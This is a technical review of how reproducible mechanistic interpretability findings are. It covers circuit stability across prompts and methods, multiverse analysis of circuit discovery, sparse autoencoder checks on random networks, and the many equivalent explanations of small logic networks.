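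Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can take countless forms. But their 15 sentence patterns produced only two main groups of circuits, so an unlimited number of wordings might need only a few circuits. Overlap was also higher in the small code models they tested, where circuits for different templates had average indices between 0.21 and 0.45. Random circuits of the same size, about 5.2% of all edges, would have an index of about 0.03.

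Some of those code models had been trained to have very few nonzero weights, which might have made them use the same circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in models with fewer nonzero weights, but so did circuits for different tasks. The overlap may have increased only because there were fewer edges that a circuit could include.

A circuit found on one prompt can also fail on another. The circuit for the senators prompt had 712 edges, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754. They shared 164 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the senators prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 0.35 more probability than the wrong one, and the circuit from the teachers prompt kept 0.26 of this difference. On the teachers prompt, the circuit from the senators prompt changed the difference from 0.12 to −0.22, so the wrong form became more probable.

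Wu and colleagues present the second result as a circuit that works against its purpose. But a circuit that did nothing would probably also give a negative number, because the rest of the network was holding activations from the corrupted prompt, which calls for the other verb form. The score for the corrupted prompt alone would show whether the circuit did worse than nothing, but they don't report it. Either way, the circuit failed to carry over to the new prompts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to find a circuit on a few examples and then edit the model.

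### When a bad score on one prompt is harmless

A circuit tested on new prompts sometimes scores very poorly on a few of them. In one of Wu and colleagues' agreement tests, unfaithfulness was low on most prompts but about 20 on one, even though they had found each prompt's circuit separately.

Such scores mostly come from dividing by a small number. If the circuit's output is off by 0.2, the unfaithfulness is 0.4 on a prompt where the model's own change is 0.5, but 20 on a prompt where that change is 0.01. Across their tasks, the researchers found that the worst scores tended to occur where the model's behaviour was weakest, while the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the behaviour was strong.

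They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with almost no behaviour to explain don't dominate. This is sensible for a summary number, but it can hide a whole template on which the circuit fails, so someone studying different wordings would need a separate number for each.

### Keeping only the edges that win a vote

Another way to get stable circuits is to leave out everything uncertain. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a vote, which can be added to any method for finding circuits:

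1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p$.
2. Find a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Include a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs (95%, for instance), exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise abstain.

Components on which the procedure abstains are left out of the final circuit. The method comes with a guarantee for up to $r$ changes to the dataset, where a change means adding, removing or replacing an example:

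$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

A changed example can affect a run only if it survives the deletion. With $r$ changed examples, the chance that none survives is $p^r$, so a component's share of the votes can move by at most $1 - p^r$. For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, one change can move the share by at most 0.4, from 0.95 down to 0.55. Two changes could move it by 0.64, which could take it below a majority, so the majority is guaranteed only up to $r = 1$.

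The proof shows only that a certified component keeps a majority of the votes. The component might not pass the 95% threshold again, so someone who repeated the whole procedure on a slightly different dataset might abstain on a component that the first analyst had certified.

Anani and colleagues ran the procedure 40 times for each of 100 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.973, much higher than the 0.561 for bootstrapped language-model circuits, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The 40 runs used the same images and differed only in the random deletions, and each run averaged over 1,000 of them. The circuits also consisted of channels in a vision model, not edges in a language model. Without the vote, the underlying method has no random step and should return the same circuit every time.

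The high agreement therefore comes largely from the procedure itself, which always leaves out components with about half the votes. An ordinary cut-off could easily include or exclude them. A more demanding test repeated the search on other image collections, with unusual backgrounds or deliberately difficult photographs. The certified circuits again generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did, though both kinds varied a lot on a collection of objects outside the original categories.

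The vote also produced smaller circuits. On GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched EAP-IG's accuracy with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. This suggests that many of the edges the procedure abstained on weren't needed for the right answer. However, the Greater-Than result used 100 prompts and a deletion probability of 0.99. A run would keep one prompt on average, and 37% of runs would keep none, so the vote must depend heavily on how the procedure treats an empty sample.

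Voting doesn't solve the problem of different wordings either. In the earlier example with an even mix of A and B, each set of edges would appear in about half the runs, so the procedure would abstain on all 200 edges and return an empty circuit. The empty result is at least a useful warning, since an ordinary search would return one of the two circuits with no sign that the other exists.

### Different edges, similar steering vectors

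Two circuits with different edges may still have much the same effect when used to steer a model. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) builds a different kind of circuit from those above, to steer Gemma-2-2B away from toxic text and from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The nodes are SAE latents at four layers. An edge joins two latents in successive SAEs if both are active on the same prompt and their decoder vectors point in roughly compatible directions. The method keeps edges that are more common on examples of the unwanted behaviour than on contrasting examples. It doesn't use patching, so an edge is not evidence that one latent affects the other.

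For each layer, the method averages the decoder vectors of the latents in the circuit. This average is the steering vector, and adding or subtracting a multiple of it changes the model's behaviour. The researchers drew two new samples of examples and repeated the whole procedure:

| Measure of agreement | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of edges | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Jaccard index of latents | 0.86 | 0.62 |
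| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The reduction in the unwanted behaviour was also nearly the same for both samples. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the high cosines to averaging, which makes the vector insensitive to exactly which edges are in the circuit. Averaging can't be the full explanation for sycophancy. An index of 0.62 means that two circuits of equal size share about 77% of their latents. If all the decoder vectors were perpendicular, the averages would have a cosine of about 0.77, not 0.97. The latents that differed between the samples probably pointed in similar directions, so one could replace another.

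This agreement holds only between the two new samples. Their circuits' edges had an average index of 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy when compared with those from the original sample, and the cosines between steering vectors fell to 0.83 and 0.77. Replacing only the contrasting examples with ordinary web text had a larger effect. The toxicity circuit kept few of its edges (an index of 0.07), but its steering vector still had a cosine of 0.60 with the original and still reduced toxicity. The sycophancy circuit kept none of its edges, and steering stopped working. The sycophancy examples are multiple-choice questions and web text is not, so the method could no longer separate sycophancy from the question format.

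## Repeating circuit discovery with other defensible settings

A faithfulness test replaces, or ablates, the activations outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in designing such a test, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what replacement values to use, and whether to ablate at every token position. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made all the same choices.

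Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit in other ways. The score rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of whole components, and fell when they ablated every token position or took replacement values from a corrupted prompt instead of an average over many prompts. When they ablated edges at specific positions, the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gave a much higher score than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's.

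A tiny transformer compiled from a known program shows why there may be no single right setting. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge matters only because it carries token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit, but replacing it with zeros destroys the positions, so the edge is included. Similarly, in IOI, ablating with zeros would include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while ablating with averages leaves that mechanism out and isolates the choice between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task.

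### Running every combination

Psychologists had already faced this general problem. Short (2026) observes in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed running the analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Later researchers extended the idea to statistical models and other choices. The analyst lists the reasonable options at each step, runs every combination (called a specification), and reports how often the conclusion changes.

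The result depends on which specifications are included. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) requires all of them to estimate the same quantity, since otherwise their results may differ because they address different questions. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends including only specifications whose causal assumptions someone would defend. In three well-known multiverses, this restriction confirmed one finding of fragility, traced another to unjustified specifications, and reversed the third. Both warnings apply to circuits, because if the ablation partly defines the task, changing the ablation may change the question.

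### A multiverse for the Mary and John task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied this design to circuit discovery in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score edges | 7, one of which failed to run |
| What to replace ablated activations with | 7 |
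| How to corrupt the prompts | 4, for the 5 ablations that use corrupted prompts |
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 4 |
| Threshold for choosing the circuit's size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Seed for sampling prompts | 5 |

Five ablations can each use four kinds of corruption, and two more ablations need no corruption, which makes 22 combinations. Multiplying by the six scoring methods that ran and by the remaining options gives 22 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications.

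For each specification, the procedure scored the edges and used the threshold to choose a circuit of 10 to 10,000 edges. A fixed program then turned the circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might give a regulator. The statement describes the circuit as lying mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed. In 8,279 specifications (52%), no circuit met the threshold, leaving 7,561 with a statement.

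The flip rate is the chance that two different specifications give different statements. If $N$ specifications produce statements and $n_c$ of them give statement $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Suppose that, of the statements from ten specifications, five name early layers, four name late layers and one names middle layers. The sum is 5 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 32, and $N(N-1)$ is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 32/90, or 64%. The most common statement has a share of 50%.

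In the real grid, the flip rate was 73.2%, out of a maximum of about 89% for the nine different statements that appeared. The most common statement, which came from 41.1% of specifications, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Mahale regards these two as contradictory, and they are contradictory as statements to a regulator, but they could still describe different parts of one computation. In the IOI circuit, some heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other name, so a program that reports only the dominant layers could output "early" for one part of the circuit and "late" for another.

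### How circuit size affects the result

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges, mostly because the circuits differ in size rather than because they disagree. A third of the surviving circuits have 10 edges, and more than a quarter have 10,000. If a 10-edge circuit lay inside a 10,000-edge one, their Jaccard index would be 0.001. Mahale's counts for each size imply that the median would be only 5% even if every smaller circuit lay inside every larger one and all circuits of the same size were identical.

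Circuits of the same size also disagree. About 21% of pairs are equal in size, and only these could have an index above 0.5. Just 1% of all pairs have an index above 0.8, which is roughly one in 20 of the equal-size pairs.

Circuit size also inflates the flip rate, partly because the statement itself mentions size. Without the size term, the flip rate falls to 57.3%. If the comparison is also limited to circuits of equal size, it falls to 27.1%. This is the fairest single figure for how often two analysts would place the behaviour in different layers, but the rate varies greatly with circuit size. Circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges always gave the same statement, probably because they include so much of the network. Among equal-size pairs with at most 2,000 edges, Mahale's figures imply that the named layers differ about 45% of the time. The lower average is therefore not very reassuring,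 since a person could only hope to read the small circuits.

The discovered circuits carry information about the model. Among circuits of equal size, the statements drawn from them differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges. Without size matching, the statements differed more often for discovered circuits (73.2%) than for random ones (67.7%), because large random circuits touch every component and so all lead to the same statement.

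The discarded specifications also affect the result. Two of the four performance measures are sufficiency, which is how well the circuit works alone, and comprehensiveness, which is how much performance the model loses without it. The threshold rejected 78% of specifications that used sufficiency but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the statements instead of the intended 25%, and a balanced set might have a different flip rate. The figures so far cover one small model on one task, though Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M.

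### Seeds compared with choices of method

Mahale also calculated the flip rate among specifications that share one setting, to find out how much a common standard would help.

| Setting held fixed | Flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| Ablation | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Edge scoring | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Size threshold | 0.707 | 0.025 |
| Corruption | 0.709 | 0.022 |
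| Prompt variant | 0.723 | 0.008 |
| Prompt-sampling seed | 0.731 | 0.0009 |

Giving two analysts the same prompts would hardly reduce their disagreement if they could still choose every other setting. Giving them the same performance measure instead would help about 150 times as much, but they would still disagree more often than not.

New prompts can still change a circuit. Measuring that effect requires specifications that differ only in the seed, as in the bootstrap tests by Méloux and colleagues, where the circuits did change. A circuit can also lose many edges to resampling and still lie mainly in the late layers, so a statement about where it lies changes less than the circuit does. An analyst who reruns one specification with 100 prompt seeds may get a narrow range of answers, but error bars based on that range leave out the disagreement that comes from the method.

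The table shows the effect of fixing one setting at a time, so it may understate what a common standard could achieve. In a separate analysis, the combination of ablation and corruption explained 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the performance measure explained 0.7%. Fixing only the ablation or only the corruption lets the other vary, so fixing both, along with the performance measure, might remove much more disagreement than the separate reductions suggest. It would also bring the specifications closer to addressing the same question, which matters if Miller and colleagues are right about ablation.

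### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case on the same model and task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Each circuit produced the right name on every prompt when all edges outside it were set to zero.

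Equal accuracy doesn't show whether these are two mechanisms or two partial views of one. Chen and colleagues argue that the model has many competing mechanisms for the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) favour the single-mechanism explanation for a simpler task. In that task, the model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to copy the next word.

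One study varied how common the words in its prompts were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, it drew three samples of prompts and found one circuit per sample in each of five Pythia models, for 75 circuits in total. The search method, ACDC, removes edges one by one if doing so changes the output very little. The circuits looked specialized, since those from different bands overlapped slightly less than those from the same band, and circuits for rarer words were larger in most of the models.

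The researchers then tested whether the edges found for only one band helped that band more than the others. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, adding these edges to the core shared by all five conditions raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. The edges were therefore useful, but almost equally so for every band.

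Other tests supported the same conclusion. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, but each circuit worked about as well on another sample's prompts as on its own. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. The researchers also copied activations at the final token position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on any circuit search.

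Makou and colleagues attribute the differing edges to redundancy. If several routes carry the same information, ACDC can remove any one of them, and small differences between prompts determine which ones it keeps.

They also checked that their tests could detect two separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six models, switching off attention heads damaged only copying, and switching off MLPs damaged only recall. The circuits for copying and recall had a Jaccard index of 0.21, and edges specific to one task gave no benefit on the other. Near-total transfer between frequency bands is therefore good evidence of a common mechanism, at least at the level of connections between components. The tests could miss a difference between bands that use the same edge at different token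 positions.

### Whether the circuits make the same mistakes

If Mahale's circuits were also interchangeable, the flip rate would only measure which version of one mechanism the search happened to return. Mahale replies that the circuits succeed on different prompts. Two circuits gave the same result, right or wrong, on 60% of prompts, but much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

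$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. If two circuits are each right on 80% of prompts, $p_e$ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so agreeing on 68% of prompts gives a kappa of 0 and agreeing on all of them gives 1. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015 overall and no more than 0.047 at any size.

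The figure shows that the circuits make different mistakes, but it is weak evidence of different mechanisms. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size. If a correct answer means ranking the indirect object above the other name, as is usual for this task, 51% is barely above chance. Two circuits performing at chance will have a kappa near zero, and neither is evidence of how the model does the task. Where accuracy averaged 95%, circuits agreed on 92% of prompts, and kappa was low because their few errors were on different prompts.

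Makou and colleagues' own circuits would fail the same test. For the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band. These circuits performed almost equally well on one another's prompts, so a kappa near zero evidently can't rule out a common mechanism.

The two studies also varied different settings. Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts and kept the ablation, the search method and each model's threshold fixed. The closest settings in Mahale's grid, the prompt seed and the prompt variant, contributed least to the flip rate, so the results are compatible. Mahale's larger effects come from the method, which Makou and colleagues varied much less. As a check, they did try EAP-IG, but its circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy at the same size as the ACDC circuits. Mahale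 used methods from the same family, so some of the disagreement may come from poor circuits rather than from alternative good ones.

Neither study therefore settles the question raised by the other. A direct test would evaluate all of Mahale's most accurate circuits with the same ablation and check whether edges found under one specification help as much under another. Even if they did, the statements about early and late layers would still differ, which matters to anyone who must rely on those statements without seeing the circuits.

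### A rule for filing circuit evidence

Mahale's interest in such statements comes from the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a recent amendment postponed the obligations for many of these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The passages Mahale quotes don't mention circuits, but a company might offer a circuit as part of its documentation.

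Mahale proposes that a company should do the following before filing one:

1. List the settings a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish the program that turns a circuit into a statement.
3. Run all the specifications and find the share $\pi^*$ that give the most common statement.
4. File the statement only if $\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement the regulator will tolerate.
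5. Report the flip rate and the number of discarded specifications as well, and break down any pooled figures.

With a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement needs a share of at least 80%. For IOI, its share was 41.1%. Mahale also tried shorter and longer statements, and versions for the person affected by a decision. The best of these, which had only two possible answers, reached 72.9%.

With this rule, the regulator doesn't have to decide which setting is correct. But the company chooses the list, so it could pass by adding near-duplicates. If five of ten specifications agree, $\pi^*$ is 50%. Adding 40 minor variants that also agree raises it to 45/50, or 90%. A statement too vague to be wrong would also pass, and so would a mistake shared by every method on the list. An independent reviewer would have to check the list and the wording, which brings back some of the judgement the rule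 was meant to avoid. A company could also reasonably narrow its claim by naming the ablation it used, so that every specification addresses the same question.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for researchers to develop that kind of judgement. It starts from two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same small network performs group operations, a mathematical generalization of arithmetic. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

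Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time after publication. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as testing activation patching with several kinds of prompt. Software would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and flag the claim if one of them turned out to be false. To avoid discouraging new methods, they say the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. The platform has no users yet, and it would depend on people doing checks that bring them little credit.

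The conflicting papers also illustrate a limit of the filing rule. A multiverse containing both analyses would have recorded a disagreement and might have stopped either explanation from being filed. Only a further study of the network showed what each had got right.

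## Tests on random networks and on networks whose mechanism is known

A rerun can repeat a method's mistakes, so a result that recurs across many reruns still needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found parts of the brain whose signal seemed to predict emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of locations it tested. With 10,000 locations and a 5% false-positive rate, for example, about 500 locations would pass the test by chance. Repeating the analysis on the same scans would have returned the same locations.

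Interpretability researchers use two kinds of control to test a method. They apply the method to a network that has learned nothing, to see whether it still produces a finding. They also use networks whose mechanism they already know, to see whether the method finds that mechanism and no other.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies, all the weights were randomized, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Others kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomized the rest. A third group had Pythia's weights from before training. For comparison, they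 also fed the trained model noise instead of embeddings, so that a token had a different vector each time it occurred.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of texts fitted each description. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noise inputs scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also similar for trained and random models in many settings.

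Random networks can produce such scores because they still process the same token similarly each time. If "lion" always enters as the same vector, its activations will still be similar after several random layers, and a latent can learn to respond to them. The description "the word lion" is then correct, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve or even amplify the sparse structure of language, but they leave the cause open.

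The latents did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In trained models, this range was wider in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, most latents at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. An average description score does not show this difference.

The scores sometimes separate trained networks from random ones. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored lower than trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference for one-layer transformers. The failure to distinguish them was clearest in the larger models, which are closer to the ones people want to explain.

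### Seed stability on a random GPT-2

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* applies the same control to stability across SAE seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same architecture and settings as for the trained model. Over a wide range of cosine cut-offs, the SAEs on the trained model had a large group of stable latents, while those on the random model had few. Descriptions of latents from the random model could still score highly.

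This makes the stable latents in GPT-2 more credible. The trained and random networks had the same architecture and SAE training procedure, so the stability must depend on something GPT-2 learned. PCA directions would fail this control because they would be just as repeatable on a random network.

The experiment doesn't show why stability collapsed. The random network's features may be mostly single tokens, as in Pythia. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 latents, so each SAE could represent only some of the tokens, and different seeds might select different ones. In that case, wider SAEs might find more stable latents even in a random network. Researchers would also need to repeat the control on larger models, where description scores are least informative.

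### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder vectors keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder vectors stay random, while the activation threshold and the decoder learn.
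- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder vector can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

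| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Description scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. In 30 comparisons across two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance every time, on probing 21 times and on editing 20 times. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the restricted SAEs match trained ones is therefore too strong. But many of the gaps are small, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

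The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting vector leaves 36% of a vector's squared length free to point in other directions. If the starting vector is perpendicular to a real feature, training can turn it until its cosine with that feature is 0.6. The closest of 73,728 random vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. The encoder can also learn freely, so a latent can be active on the right inputs even when its decoder vector points partly away from the feature.

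After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE in this work explained 80% of the variance (86% at the end of training), and most of its decoder vectors still pointed close to their initial directions. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while its dictionary still reflects its seed, which helps to explain seed dependence.

SAEs might still learn meaningful groups of latents even if the individual latents are arbitrary, as the shared subspaces in GPT-2 suggest. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and edit latents one at a time. They also found that when the probe could use five latents, the best restricted SAE was only 3% to 8% less accurate than the trained one. But the unstable latents in GPT-2 cover about 500 dimensions, so a probe with five latents can't test whether such groups are meaningful.

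### Comparing a result with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random-network control into a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomized versions of the network, counts how many score at least as high as the trained one, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number scoring at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If 2 of 100 random networks reach the trained network's score, $p$ is 3/101, or about 0.03. Even with only 20 random networks, $p$ can fall below 0.05, because it is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them reaches that score.

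The researchers tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. But they did not score significantly higher at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. The reviews contain words like "awful", and a random network preserves enough of that information for a probe to use. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only at BERT's middle layers.

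The choice of random network determines what the test can show. One study tested whether Pythia-160M builds a map of the world by keeping its trained embeddings and randomizing the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and clearly better by the final layers. Much of the geographical information was already in the embeddings. A comparison with a fully random network would have attributed all of it to training without showing which part of the network held it.

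Claims about circuits need similar comparisons. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), switching off four attention heads in a small model reduced its accuracy at recalling a code word from about 0.96 to 0.20. Switching off four other heads in the same layer made no difference, so the drop depended on which heads were switched off. A different description of the computation might still fit the evidence equally well.

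### One logic function, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, before they measured how circuits change under resampling. They trained networks to compute simple logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every circuit that each network could contain, which was feasible because the networks were small.

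An invented network with four hidden neurons shows how several circuits can pass. Its inputs are $a$ and $b$, and its neurons are

$$h_1 = a + b, \quad h_2 = \max(a + b - 1, 0), \quad h_3 = \max(a - b, 0), \quad h_4 = \max(b - a, 0)$$

The output is $h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$, and the network answers "true" if this exceeds 0.5.

| $a, b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | First pair only | Second pair only | Full output |
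|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute XOR correctly on every input without $h_3$ and $h_4$, and vice versa. The two pairs use different algorithms: $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute "at least one but not both", while $h_3$ and $h_4$ compute "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Of the 15 possible sets of hidden neurons, 6 compute XOR perfectly.

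A neuron can also have several interpretations. An analyst could label $h_1$ as OR by counting the values 1 and 2 as true, or as AND by counting only 2 as true. If the circuit includes all four neurons, both labels are consistent with the output on every input.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a real XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, giving more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

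They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that carry out the steps of each. To test a match, they set those neurons to their values on another input, made the same swap in the algorithm, and compared the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

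As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading.

Such counts overstate the number of truly different explanations. In the invented network, four of the six perfect circuits just add neurons to a smaller perfect circuit. The number of readings also multiplies with each neuron, so six neurons with three possible labels each would allow 729. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, unless a circuit has to be minimal, one can always add a variable that doesn't affect the output and get another faithful description. Requiring the smallest circuit helps, but finding it is computationally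 intractable in general, and there can be more than one. The invented network has two, each with two neurons.

### Stricter tests

The invented network has six perfect circuits partly because the test ran each circuit alone, which doesn't show whether the neurons outside it matter. Suppose the input is (0, 0) and an experimenter sets $h_3$ to 1. The network's answer changes to "true", but a circuit made of $h_1$ and $h_2$ predicts no change. Similar interventions on the other neurons rule out every circuit except the one with all four. Raising $h_1$ from 0 to 1 on the input (0, 0) also changes the answer, which rules out the AND label for $h_1$, since both values count as false under that label.

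The stricter test leaves only one explanation, that the network computes XOR in two ways at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and proves a similar result for a simpler network, in which two neurons each copy the input. It also proves that if at least one explanation is perfect, adding interventions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations.

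Redundancy can also make standard searches miss parts of a mechanism. Makou and colleagues note that if either of two pathways is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one at a time changes nothing, so the search misses both. Restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run would find both. When a behaviour needs several components in sequence, corrupting them one at a time finds them all, while restoring them one at a time finds only the last.

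Interchange tests are also weak when researchers transform the activations before matching them to an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that there is always a transformation that produces a match. In its experiments, increasingly complex transformations produced matches with various algorithms, even in networks that couldn't do the task. If the transformation can be arbitrarily complex, even a perfect match is therefore little evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

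One remedy is a stricter definition of a match, such as constructive abstraction, which *Parasite Features* (2026) describes. It requires that, for every pair of inputs, swapping the values of a set of neurons has the same effect as swapping the algorithm's variable. Looser definitions let the researcher transform the activations first. The strict definition rules out many artefacts, but it could miss a real variable that the network stores as a direction across many neurons. A compromise is to allow only simple transformations and run the same search on a random network.

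### Accepting several explanations

Several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts what the network does or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Explanations can also differ in their level of detail. At one extreme, a single variable that computes the whole network's output is a perfectly faithful description, but a useless one. Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicts between explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, so differences in detail can't explain their results.

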